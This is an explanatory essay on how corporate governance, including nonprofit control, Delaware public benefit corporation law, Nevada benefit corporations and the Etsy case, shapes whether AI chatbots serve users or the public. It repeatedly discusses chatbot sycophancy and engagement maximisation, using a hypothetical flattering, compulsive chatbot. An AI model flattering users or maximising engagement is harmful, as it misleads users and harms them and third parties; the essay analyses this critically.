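# How corporate governance shapes whether AI serves customers or the public

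## Customers, the public and the path from a company's owners to its product

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who runs a company, whose interests they must consider, and who can sue or replace them. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. The directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders.

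Some of the best-known artificial intelligence companies have deliberately changed this arrangement. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit and later set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's board so that it could raise money from investors. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces both designs to the worry that directors who answer to investors might take risks with a dangerous technology.

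Much of that worry was about catastrophe. Chatbot users meet commercial pressure in a plainer form, as a product tuned to hold their attention or please them. It is far from obvious that a sentence about humanity in a company's certificate of incorporation (the legal document that founds the company and sets its purpose and share classes) affects how the company tunes its product.

### Four interests in one conversation

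Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister about caring for their mother. He gives a free chatbot his side of the story and asks it to help him write a message telling her that she has never done her share.

In the moment, he wants agreement and a sharp draft. A week later, he might well wish the chatbot had asked how his sister would describe the same events, or had suggested waiting until morning. He pays nothing, so if the service carries advertising, the money comes from companies that want him to stay on the screen and notice what they sell. His sister will receive the message even though she never opened the app.

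A single reply can serve or fail four interests: what users choose in the moment, what they would endorse on reflection, what paying customers or advertisers want, and the interests of people outside the sale. These often coincide. When an employer buys a coding assistant for a programmer, both want code that runs, and both find out fairly soon whether they got it. The interests diverge most easily when the user can't judge the answer or would rather not judge it.

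Sycophancy and engagement maximisation are the usual ways a product goes wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Engagement maximisation means designing a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits, whether or not the user benefits. A product can have one fault without the other. A chatbot that tells a user he is entirely right and then stops is sycophantic, but it does little to increase his screen time. A chatbot that gives honest advice may still be designed to maximise engagement if it ends every answer with a tempting new question.

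The second interest, users' considered judgement, is harder to serve. A company can count clicks, ratings and cancellations, but it does not see what a user thinks a week later. If it guesses, it may guess wrong and lecture an adult who only wanted help with a letter. What users would endorse on reflection is therefore a standard for judging products, but a poor reason to override what they ask for.

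### From the board to the reply

Suppose the chatbot does flatter him. Five steps connect that reply to the company's legal form:

1. Who elects the directors. It may be the shareholders at large, a founder with extra votes, a nonprofit or a trust.
2. What the directors may weigh when they decide, such as profit alone or profit alongside a public purpose.
3. How the company earns money, whether from subscriptions, sales to businesses or advertising.
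4. What product teams are measured on. A team with a target for daily visits will build different features from a team with a target for correct answers.
5. What the model is trained on, which can include users' own ratings of its replies.

A legal form acts directly only on the first two. Everything after that depends on people using the power the form gives them. Directors have to turn down a line of business or ask how a target affects users, and managers have to apply the answer in training. A board with an admirable purpose but no interest in product metrics could oversee the same chatbot as a board with no purpose.

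A company that needs a great deal of money and scarce staff has to keep its investors and employees content, so they can also put pressure on the board, whatever the company's founding documents require.

### Why a limit on profit could protect buyers

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the classic case that an organization's legal form matters. He argued in 1980 that nonprofits arise where ordinary contracts fail. A parent who leaves a child at a nursery, for example, cannot watch the staff, so an owner can hire cheaper, worse staff and keep the savings. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. Those people therefore have less to gain from cutting corners, and buyers who know this may prefer nonprofits.

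Glaeser and Shleifer turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). One of their examples, taken from the economist Burton Weisbrod, is that for-profit nursing homes evidently used more sedatives than nonprofit ones, since sedation is a cheap way to keep patients calm. A chatbot that soothes users when it should inform them is somewhat similar.

In the model, a founder first chooses between for-profit and nonprofit status, then sells one unit of a good at a price that reflects the quality buyers expect. The founder decides how much quality to deliver only after being paid, and no court can verify the result. Quality *q* costs *c(q)*, and each further unit of quality costs more than the one before. Low quality also does the founder non-monetary harm, through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation, and each unit of quality reduces this harm by *b*.

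A for-profit founder keeps improving the product until the cash cost of one more unit, written *c′(q)*, equals the benefit *b*:

*c′(q) = b*

A nonprofit founder can take the surplus only as perquisites, such as a nicer office or longer holidays. A dollar of these is worth *d* to the founder, where *d* is less than 1. Spending a dollar on quality therefore means giving up something worth less than a dollar, and the condition becomes:

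*d · c′(q) = b*

Suppose *c(q)* = *q*²/2, so that *c′(q)* = *q*, and that *b* = 2 and *d* = 1/2. The for-profit founder then chooses a quality of 2, and the nonprofit founder chooses 4. They have the same conscience, since *b* is the same for both, but the nonprofit founder has less use for the money saved by cheating.

A selfish founder would accept such a handicap because buyers foresee the difference in quality and pay for it. In the model the price is *z* − *m*(*Q* − *q*), where *Q* is the best possible quality, *z* is what buyers would pay for it, and *m* is how much less they would pay for each unit of quality below *Q*. The table sets *Q* at 5 and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column shows what the founder ends up with, after counting perquisites at half their cost and subtracting the non-cash loss from falling short of *Q*.

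| Market | Form | Quality | Price | Surplus | Founder's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers care a lot (*m* = 4, *z* = 22) | For-profit | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| | Nonprofit | 4 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Buyers care little (*m* = 1, *z* = 22) | For-profit | 2 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| | Nonprofit | 4 | 21 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Buyers care a lot, and the good is very valuable (*m* = 4, *z* = 40) | For-profit | 2 | 28 | 26 | 20 |
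| | Nonprofit | 4 | 36 | 28 | 12 |

Nonprofit status is the better choice for a founder only in the first market. In the third, which is the interesting one for AI, buyers mind poor quality just as much as in the first, but there is so much money to be made that a founder would rather accept the lower price and keep the cash. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude more generally that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. They add that the promise works only if the founder cannot collect the revenue first and convert to for-profit status later, a condition that matters to any company thinking of changing its form.

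Less of this carries over to the AI companies than one might hope. A PBC may pay out profits like any other company, so in the model's terms it leaves *d* at 1, and the mechanism that raised quality from 2 to 4 is missing. The form could still raise quality through *b*, by attracting founders and directors who mind more about bad work or by making bad work more embarrassing, but that depends on people and reputation.

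The buyers in the model also differ from the man with the quarrel. They dislike low quality and correctly foresee how much of it they will get. He may enjoy the low-quality answer and come back for another, in which case the company does not have to lower its price. The price in the model does not account for the effect on his sister.

Hansmann's theory also fits some of the evidence poorly. According to *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), buyers now have far more information in some of his standard cases (through university rankings, for instance), while dental practices are mostly for-profit even though patients can judge very little. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) points to Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that widened access to capital in developing countries although nothing barred them from distributing profits. *Rethinking the contract‐failure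 theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It also argues that the central comparison in the model above, between what a nonprofit manager and a for-profit manager would each gain from cheating, is a methodological mistake.

Some studies found little clear difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer replied that quality which can't be written into a contract may be just as hard for researchers to measure. That is a fair reply, but it makes their theory difficult to refute. Their list of substitutes for nonprofit status is perhaps more useful here. Reputation and competition can deter a for-profit seller from cutting quality, provided customers can eventually recognise bad work and leave.

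### How good intentions wear away

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how a company that starts with a sincere purpose, and with shareholders who share it, might still lose that purpose. They respond to Milton Friedman's argument that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals and governments. They say this argument fails when the same activity produces both the profit and the harm, because shareholders often cannot use their dividends to undo the damage afterwards.

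In their numerical example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. The clean choice is better for society, which gains $100 from it and only $90 from the polluting one. A shareholder would vote for the clean choice if she gave the damage more than five sixths of the weight she gives to profit. If most shareholders were like her, most would vote for the clean choice.

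Then a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and says that anyone who refuses to sell will get only $110 once he is in control. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not settle the matter, so she does not feel responsible for the outcome and takes the better price. The bidder wins, switches to the dirty method and makes a profit of $30. Nobody does the reverse, because a well-meaning buyer would have to pay $150 for a company and then turn it into one that earns $100.

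Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. It is a special case of mission drift, in which other aims, usually revenue, gradually replace an organisation's stated purpose. They see limits to it today, because American courts have made it hard for a bidder to threaten reluctant sellers with a much lower price, and modern takeover defences in effect force the bidder to win a vote, in which conscientious shareholders can say no. They think the drift survives partly because many directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value.

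Hart and Zingales also consider what a founder could do about it, and AI companies have since adopted some version of most of the devices they list: shares with extra votes, a mission written into the charter, a board that picks its own successors, and a foundation holding a large block of shares. Each has drawbacks. If nobody can remove a board, for example, it stays in place even when it is incompetent. Hart and Zingales also wonder whether anyone could write a mission clear enough to enforce for a benefit corporation, which is what most states other than Delaware call the PBC.

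The takeover story fits AI companies badly. When the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so no raider could have bought them up from scattered public shareholders. The chapter attributes the drift to a different cause. Young companies cannot afford to pay scarce engineers and suppliers of computing power entirely in cash, so they also offer them a share of future profits. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". They want profits as shareholders do, but unlike an ordinary shareholder, they can stop the company from working by leaving.

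The main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and supplier of computing power, and Altman was back within days. The board had no duty to maximise anyone's profit, but its decision was still reversed. Employees had money at stake. A share sale that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

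The account of motives is speculative, as the chapter states. Employees would have behaved the same way if they had backed Altman out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly. The structural point about equity is harder to dismiss. Equity gives a profit motive to the people who set product targets and train models, and a company's legal form does not affect those steps on the path from owners to product. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, a nonprofit parent that lets its staff hold shares in a for-profit subsidiary restores much of the strong profit incentive that its nonprofit status was supposed to soften.

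### Directors' incentives and directors' latitude

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced that its members would run their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) asked what reason directors would have to keep such a promise when keeping it cost shareholders money.

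They looked at twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board. Shares made up 56% of the average pay of outside directors, and 91% of the chief executives' pay depended on performance, mostly financial. Only three of the companies tied the chief executive's bonus to any quantified measure of how groups other than shareholders fared, and at one of these, Marriott, guest satisfaction counted for 2% of the total. Directors' career incentives also favor shareholders, since directors whom shareholders like keep their seats and gain new ones. Customers and communities cannot vote for directors. In a 2020 summary of the argument, Bebchuk and Tallarita add that even where state laws expressly let directors consider other groups in the sale of a company, directors bargained for shareholders and themselves and made little use of that freedom to benefit anyone else.

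A company that depends on subscriptions has a commercial reason to give subscribers what they will pay for, and Bebchuk and Tallarita expect companies to treat people well whenever it is profitable. That incentive covers what users want in the moment and what whoever supplies the revenue wants. It covers what users would endorse on reflection only when regret leads them to cancel, and it does nothing for the sister. Bebchuk and Tallarita would rely on regulation to protect interests like hers, and they fear that faith in public-spirited boards will delay it.

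Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument assumes that shareholders choose the directors, so it applies more strongly to some AI companies than to others. It applies fully to a public benefit corporation with an ordinary shareholder vote, because that legal form changes what directors may consider but not their incentives. A company where a nonprofit or trust elects directors departs from the assumption, and Bebchuk and Tallarita themselves hold that a real fix would need new rules for electing directors as well as new pay arrangements. Whether the people who run the nonprofit or trust then act independently can only be judged case by case.

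The main reply to these arguments is that directors already have wide discretion to serve people other than shareholders. Elhauge (2021), in *The Inevitability and Desirability of the Corporate Discretion to Advance Stakeholder Interests*, argues that this discretion is both unavoidable and desirable. It comes partly from the business judgment rule, under which courts decline to second-guess decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest. Hart and Zingales give the example of Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and said that his duty to shareholders required it. They argue that he could safely have declined to raise it by pointing to the damage to the company's reputation.

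Bebchuk and Tallarita read the law more strictly. They cite Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, for the view that directors there must treat stockholder welfare as their only goal, "within the limits of their discretion". The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A director can almost certainly defend giving users honest answers on the grounds that it builds long-term trust, though she may be in legal trouble if she says openly that she is sacrificing shareholders for users.

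If that is right, an ordinary corporation could already decline to build a flattering chatbot, and directors who allow one cannot say the law required it. Permission to consider the public would then add little by itself, because most boards effectively had it before the PBC existed. The PBC's balancing duty could add an obligation, if someone has both the right and a reason to enforce it.

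## What Delaware's public benefit corporation law requires

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules are in eight short sections, 361 to 368, of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Under section 361, the rest of Delaware's corporate law still applies to a PBC unless one of these sections changes it. The easiest way to see what the form adds is therefore to compare how an ordinary board and a PBC's board would make the same decision.

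Suppose a publicly traded company has one billion shares, priced at $83 each, and a chatbot with 100 million users. Its managers propose making the chatbot warmer, more flattering and harder to stop using. The change will bring in an extra $50 million a year. The company's research suggests that it will also make life worse for 0.1% of users, or 100,000 people, who will, for example, sleep less or fall out with people close to them. The company therefore gains $500 a year for each person it harms. The change is legal, and the board approves it.

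### The same decision in an ordinary corporation

An ordinary Delaware board has room to approve the change or refuse it, and gets into trouble mainly by giving the wrong reason.

The best-known Delaware case is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist, and eBay owned 28.4% of it. The site charged for very few of its listings, and the two men did not want to charge for more. After eBay began to compete with craigslist, they took several steps against it, including adopting a "poison pill", a device that makes it very expensive for anyone to build up a large holding. In this case, it stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block. Newmark and Buckmaster said they feared that eBay would one day buy control from their heirs and abandon the site's public-service mission to make more money.

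Chancellor William Chandler struck down craigslist's poison pill. He admired the directors' wish to serve communities, but they had chosen to form a for-profit corporation and had accepted millions of dollars from eBay. He wrote that directors of such a company have to promote its value for shareholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that."

The judgment is narrower than that line suggests. Because directors can use a poison pill to entrench themselves, Chandler required Newmark and Buckmaster to show that theirs was reasonable, which is a harder test than the business judgment rule. He also found that they had adopted it to punish eBay for competing. He did not order craigslist to charge more, and as majority owners the two could keep the site mostly free. Chandler accepted that courts will not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or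 a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders.

The chatbot company's board could therefore turn down the $50 million to preserve users' trust. It would run a real legal risk only if the directors recorded in the minutes that the change would be very profitable for decades but that they did not want to make money that way.

A separate question is whether a shareholder could sue the board for approving the change. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, brought a similar suit. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and such investors usually own shares in companies across nearly the whole economy. They lose money if Meta profits at the expense of the rest of the economy. McRitchie argued that directors must therefore manage Meta for shareholders as diversified investors. He alleged that Meta had instead put engagement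 ahead of users' safety, citing press reports of the company's internal research. That research found, among other things, that heavier use of Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

To apply McRitchie's theory to the chatbot, suppose an investor owns 1% of the chatbot company and 1% of every other company. Her share of the extra $50 million is $500,000. If the harmed users cost their employers and insurers $80 million in lost work and medical treatment, her share of that loss is $800,000. She would be better off if the board had refused, and under his theory the board would have to consider her loss.

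In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company. Under that rule, the chatbot company's board would count the $50 million and could ignore the $80 million. Laster called the harm that companies impose on outsiders "a serious concern" but thought state corporate law was the wrong tool for it, because companies that disliked stricter rules in Delaware could incorporate in another state. He preferred regulation, which Delaware supports by treating directors as disloyal if they knowingly break the law for profit.

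Laster also drew on an objection by the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that a duty to diversified investors could easily hurt the public. Investors who own every company in an industry may do best if those companies produce less and raise their prices.

A victory for McRitchie would have done less for users than it might seem, because harm to the 100,000 people would have counted only to the extent that it reduced some other company's profits.

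Laster added that anyone who wanted directors to have different duties could write them into a company's certificate of incorporation. He cited the PBC statute as an example of the kind of change Delaware permits.

### What a PBC's board has to weigh

Under section 362, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. The law defines this broadly as any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific or technological, for example, and it only has to reach one category of people. The company must identify itself as a PBC in the heading of its certificate. Sections 364 and 366 require similar labels on share certificates and in notices of shareholder meetings.

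Section 365(a) contains the balancing duty. The duty covers harmed users because the company's conduct materially affects them, whatever benefit the certificate names. If the chatbot company's stated purpose were to advance science, its directors would still have to weigh the harm to the 100,000 users. They would also have to weigh any material harm to a user's sister who had never opened the app.

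An ordinary board can put the research aside once it concludes that the harm will not hurt the business, but a PBC's board has to weigh the harm even if no affected user will ever cancel, complain or sue.

However, the statute does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. Directors who think the harm to each affected user outweighs $500 a year can refuse the change and openly give that reason, without looking for a business excuse. Directors who think the opposite can approve it, and the public benefit may even help their case. If the certificate promises wide access to AI, the board could reason that the extra $50 million will pay for free accounts for students.

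A company can set stricter rules for its directors in its certificate of incorporation than the law does. OpenAI's certificate, for example, bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. Without such a clause, two conscientious PBC boards could read the same research and make opposite decisions, and both would comply with the law.

The duty belongs to the board, but a product team may adjust a chatbot many times without asking the directors. The eight sections don't specify which product decisions must go to the board.

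### How the law protects directors

Section 365(b) sets a low bar for a balancing decision. A director satisfies her duties to the company and its shareholders if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". An informed, disinterested decision therefore meets the standard even if most sensible people would have decided differently.

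If the chatbot company's directors saw only the revenue forecast, a shareholder could argue that they were not informed. A director who owned an advertising agency that stood to profit from the change would not be disinterested. But if independent directors read the research, discussed it properly and voted for the $50 million, section 365(b) would very probably protect them.

Under section 365(c), owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would also do so in an ordinary corporation. A director with most of her savings in the company's stock can therefore count as disinterested when she weighs its profits against the welfare of its users. Bebchuk and Tallarita's worry about the incentives of directors paid largely in shares applies here, because the law can treat those directors as disinterested.

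Section 365(c) also limits directors' liability for damages. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest is not considered disloyal or in bad faith for failing to balance. Directors of a company with the usual clause in its certificate would therefore owe no damages if they had simply balanced badly. A shareholder could still ask the court for an order, such as one stopping the company from making the change.

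For thirteen years, it was unclear how a court would apply these requirements. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law until July 29, 2026, when the court decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC whose mission, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), is to give international students access to finance for their education. In early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and risked breaching the terms of its existing loans. Two of its lenders, which were also shareholders, offered new financing that would raise their combined ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. One of them had two representatives on MPower's board, so the board gave the decision to a special committee of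 independent directors. The committee hired its own advisers, looked for other offers and accepted the deal. Other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink, sued the committee's members for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims under section 365(b). The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They criticised its search for a better financial offer but did not challenge how it had weighed the other interests, such as the students'. Cook also read the phrase about "sound judgment" as ruling out only corporate waste, which in Delaware law is roughly a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would agree to it.

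Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that section 365(b) works as a statutory business judgment rule. They advise PBC boards to record in their minutes and papers that they considered each of the three interests. This is a sensible way to avoid a lawsuit, and it suggests how little a board might have to do to comply. A paragraph in the minutes would not help the 100,000 users much, although writing it would at least require someone to ask about them.

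The first court case to test the balancing duty was a dispute over shareholders' money, and the duty helped the directors defend themselves. Nobody in the case argued that the board had given the public too little weight, so Cook did not have to decide what would count as too little.

### Who finds out and who can sue

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

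The board picks both the goals and the measures. The chatbot company could measure public benefit by the number of people who use its free service, and making the chatbot more addictive might well raise that number. A careful shareholder might ask why the report contained nothing on users' wellbeing, but users might never see the report, because the company does not have to publish it. A company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can require publication, more frequent reports or certification by an outside body, but the statute does not. Many benefit corporations have failed to produce even the reports that their states require.

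The right to sue is narrower still. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The 100,000 harmed users therefore cannot sue the directors for failing to balance their interests with those of stockholders. They may have claims under consumer-protection or product-liability law, but they would have the same claims against an ordinary corporation.

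Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares when they sue. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

At $83 a share, the plaintiffs need 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. Two percent of the chatbot company's one billion shares would be 20 million shares, worth $1.66 billion. The $2 million test is easier to meet at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

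Shareholders in a private company don't have the $2 million alternative. If the same company were unlisted at the same value, a dissatisfied shareholder would need allies with $1.66 billion of its stock. Large investors, founders and perhaps some early employees might hold that much between them, but they also gain the most from the extra $50 million. A stock market listing would therefore make the balancing duty far easier to enforce, even though people usually expect a listing to increase the pressure for profit.

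Even then, few people would have a reason to enforce it. A shareholder with the minimum $2 million holding who stopped the change would give up a claim to only about $1,200 of the additional $50 million a year, but she would gain nothing financially from winning, and the lawsuit could cost her a great deal. The most likely plaintiff is a shareholder who cares about the harm for other reasons. McRitchie's suit suggests that such people exist, although a PBC plaintiff would need far more than the few shares a campaigner might buy.

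Suing over balancing is harder for shareholders in a PBC because they need a minimum holding. Ordinary corporations set no minimum for a derivative suit, a case that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, according to an open casebook on H2O. The PBC minimum applies only to claims about balancing, so a small shareholder can still sue over, say, a director's secret deal with a supplier.

| The chatbot change | Ordinary corporation | Listed PBC at $83 a share |
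|---|---|---|
| May the board approve it? | Yes | Yes, after weighing the harm |
| May the board refuse it? | Yes, if refusal could plausibly benefit shareholders | Yes, and it may openly give the users' welfare as the reason |
| What must the board do? | Pursue long-term value for shareholders within the law | Balance profit, affected people and the stated benefit within the law |
| What could shareholders sue over? | A conflict of interest, gross carelessness or waste | The same, and a failure to balance if they hold at least 24,097 shares |
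| Can users sue over the board's duties? | No | No |

### When someone wants to buy the company

The public benefit corporation form makes the clearest difference when a company is for sale. The rule for ordinary corporations comes from a 1986 takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's board preferred a bid from the private equity firm Forstmann Little, partly because Forstmann had promised to support the value of notes Revlon had issued. As Laster recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had by then become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders" and were not free to favour the noteholders.

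Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation when Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy it for $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion. Its directors had no general duty to put the company up for sale, and they had at first adopted a poison pill to resist him. But once they decided on a cash sale, they had a duty to get shareholders the best price they reasonably could. They could not accept a lower offer from another buyer to protect content moderation or the site's role in public debate, even though many people worried about what Musk would do to both.

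If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors would have had to weigh those worries and could have preferred a lower offer from a buyer they trusted more, but it is far from clear that the outcome would have changed. The directors would have had to find such a buyer. They could also have discussed the likely effects on users, accepted Musk's offer anyway and relied on section 365(b). Twitter's shareholders had to approve the sale and voted for it overwhelmingly, and the PBC form would not have given users a vote.

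*Drakes Landing* confirms that directors of a PBC have no duty to seek the best price to the exclusion of everything else. Cook held that such a duty would conflict with the statute. He left open whether courts should apply what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny to these sales. Under that test, a judge would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a reasonable range, which is more demanding than asking whether the decision was waste.

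Suppose two buyers want the chatbot company. One offers $100 a share and plans to make the product even more compulsive, while the other offers $97 and promises to reverse the change. If both offers are in cash and equally likely to go through, an ordinary corporation's board that has decided to sell must take the $100. A PBC's board may take the $97, which would cost its shareholders $3 billion. Users would benefit only if the directors accepted the lower offer and the buyer then kept its promise.

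### Entering and leaving the form

A buyer who owns all the shares can also change the certificate and turn the PBC back into an ordinary corporation. This used to be harder for shareholders. Under the 2013 law, an ordinary corporation needed approval from holders of 90% of each class of shares to become a PBC, and a PBC needed approval from two thirds to become an ordinary corporation again. The law also gave shareholders who objected to a conversion appraisal rights, which let them demand that the company pay them the fair value of their shares in cash. Delaware lowered the 90% requirement to two thirds in 2015. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still contained a section on these votes and appraisal rights.

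In 2020 the legislature removed the special votes and the appraisal rights that went with them. A company can now usually become a PBC, or stop being one, with the approval of a majority of its outstanding shares, unless its certificate requires more. That section now only bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. The 2020 act also made the protection against damages automatic for PBC directors without a conflict; previously, companies had to write it into their certificates. And it extended the ownership threshold from derivative suits to every kind of suit over the balancing requirement.

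Easier exit made the form less frightening to investors, which probably encouraged more companies to adopt it. It also weakened a company's commitment to its public benefit, because in Glaeser and Shleifer's model a later conversion undoes such a commitment. A PBC without extra protection in its certificate keeps its purpose only as long as holders of a majority of the voting shares want to keep it. The bidder in Hart and Zingales's story of amoral drift would need to buy only a majority of the votes to remove the public benefit.

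### Nevada's stricter duties and its closed courtroom

Nevada, which competes with Delaware to attract companies, has stricter written requirements. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* (2026) chapter, every benefit corporation must pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive effect on society and the environment taken as a whole. A single narrow cause is not enough. The company must also assess itself against a standard developed by an independent body and post an annual report on its website.

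Nevada's directors must consider how their actions and omissions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. The law lists customers as beneficiaries of the company's public purpose, so the directors of a Nevada chatbot company would clearly have to consider the 100,000 users. As in Delaware, however, directors need not give priority to any interest, including that of customers, unless the company has stated that it intends to favour a particular public benefit.

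Giving up benefit corporation status is harder in Nevada than in Delaware. Nevada requires approval by at least two thirds of the votes in every class of shares, and shareholders who normally have no vote get one on this question. Someone who bought a bare majority of a Nevada benefit corporation therefore could not immediately abolish its public purpose, something a majority buyer in Delaware could usually do.

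Nevada restricts enforcement nearly as tightly as Delaware. The only way to challenge a failure to pursue the public benefit, or a breach of the directors' duties under the chapter, is through a "benefit enforcement proceeding." Nevada Revised Statutes' *Actions or claims against benefit corporations, directors or officers* (2022) allows only the company itself, or someone suing derivatively on its behalf, to bring one. Neither users nor the state's attorney general therefore have a direct claim to enforce the company's purpose. The attorney general can still enforce laws that apply to every company, such as those against deceptive trade practices.

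A successful plaintiff would not collect much either. Under the 2025 text of the same section in the Nevada Revised Statutes, a benefit corporation cannot be made to pay money damages for failing to create a public benefit. If the company broke the rules without justification, the court may order it to repay the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees. The chatbot company could therefore pay for the lawsuit without compensating the users it had harmed.

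## Etsy and the record of benefit corporations

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, could have been an early test of Delaware's law. It went public in 2015 with a certificate of social responsibility, which it had to become a public benefit corporation by 2017 to keep. It gave up the certificate instead. Its sellers and buyers have left a fuller record of what followed than exists for most companies that became public benefit corporations.

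### A private label with a legal deadline

Etsy opened in 2005 and earns its money by charging sellers a share of each sale. In 2012 B Lab, an American nonprofit, certified it as a B Corp, a private label for companies that meet B Lab's standards for social and environmental performance. A benefit corporation, by contrast, is a legal form under state law that a company can adopt without having its performance assessed.

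B Lab, which drafted the model law for benefit corporations and lobbied states to pass it, required companies it certified to adopt that legal form within four years of their own state offering it. *The Curious Case of Etsy*, on the corporate-law blog The Race to the Bottom, pointed out that Etsy was still an ordinary Delaware corporation when it went public. Delaware had passed its law in 2013, so Etsy's deadline was 2017.

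Converting would have been easy before the listing. The law firm Hanson Bridgett explained in *Etsy's IPO* (2015) that Etsy's voting agreements required anyone with more than 5% of the shares to vote for conversion if the board approved it. Those agreements ended on the day of the listing. After that, the board would have to persuade public shareholders, and by the 2017 deadline Delaware law required the consent of two thirds of the shares. Etsy went public without converting, even though its listing document, quoted by Posner (2015), warned investors that losing B Corp status could harm its reputation.

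The label also constrained Etsy less than it seemed to. Shortly before going public, Etsy rearranged its subsidiaries so that its foreign profits would be taxed at Ireland's low rate. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness called this a tax dodge and hoped B Lab would reject it, but B Lab found it reasonable, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2016).

### Investors and a new chief executive

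When Etsy went public in April 2015, its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, said that the company succeeded only when its sellers did, so "we don't have to make a choice between people and profit". By February 2016 the shares had lost more than 75% of their value. In the third quarter of 2016 Etsy lost $2.5 million on revenue of $88 million.

Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, attribute what came next to shareholder power. An activist investor, Black-and-White Capital, bought into Etsy, and private equity firms demanded that the company focus more on its finances. In 2017 the board replaced Dickerson with Josh Silverman, a former head of Skype, and laid off 8% of the staff at the same time. Over the year, Etsy cut more than a fifth of its workforce.

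In November 2017 Silverman announced that Etsy would not convert and would therefore give up the B Corp label. In his statement, which EcommerceBytes printed in full in *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure*, he called conversion complicated and untested for a listed company. The first listed company to convert, the software firm Veeva, did so more than three years later. He also wrote that an ordinary corporation gave Etsy "adequate flexibility" to serve everyone with a stake in it, which is roughly Elhauge's argument about directors' discretion.

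Silverman promised to include social goals in employees' performance targets, including his own, and to report progress to a committee of the board. Performance targets are one of the steps between a board's decisions and the product, and converting to a PBC does not change them. But this was only a promise by management, which could drop it without asking anyone.

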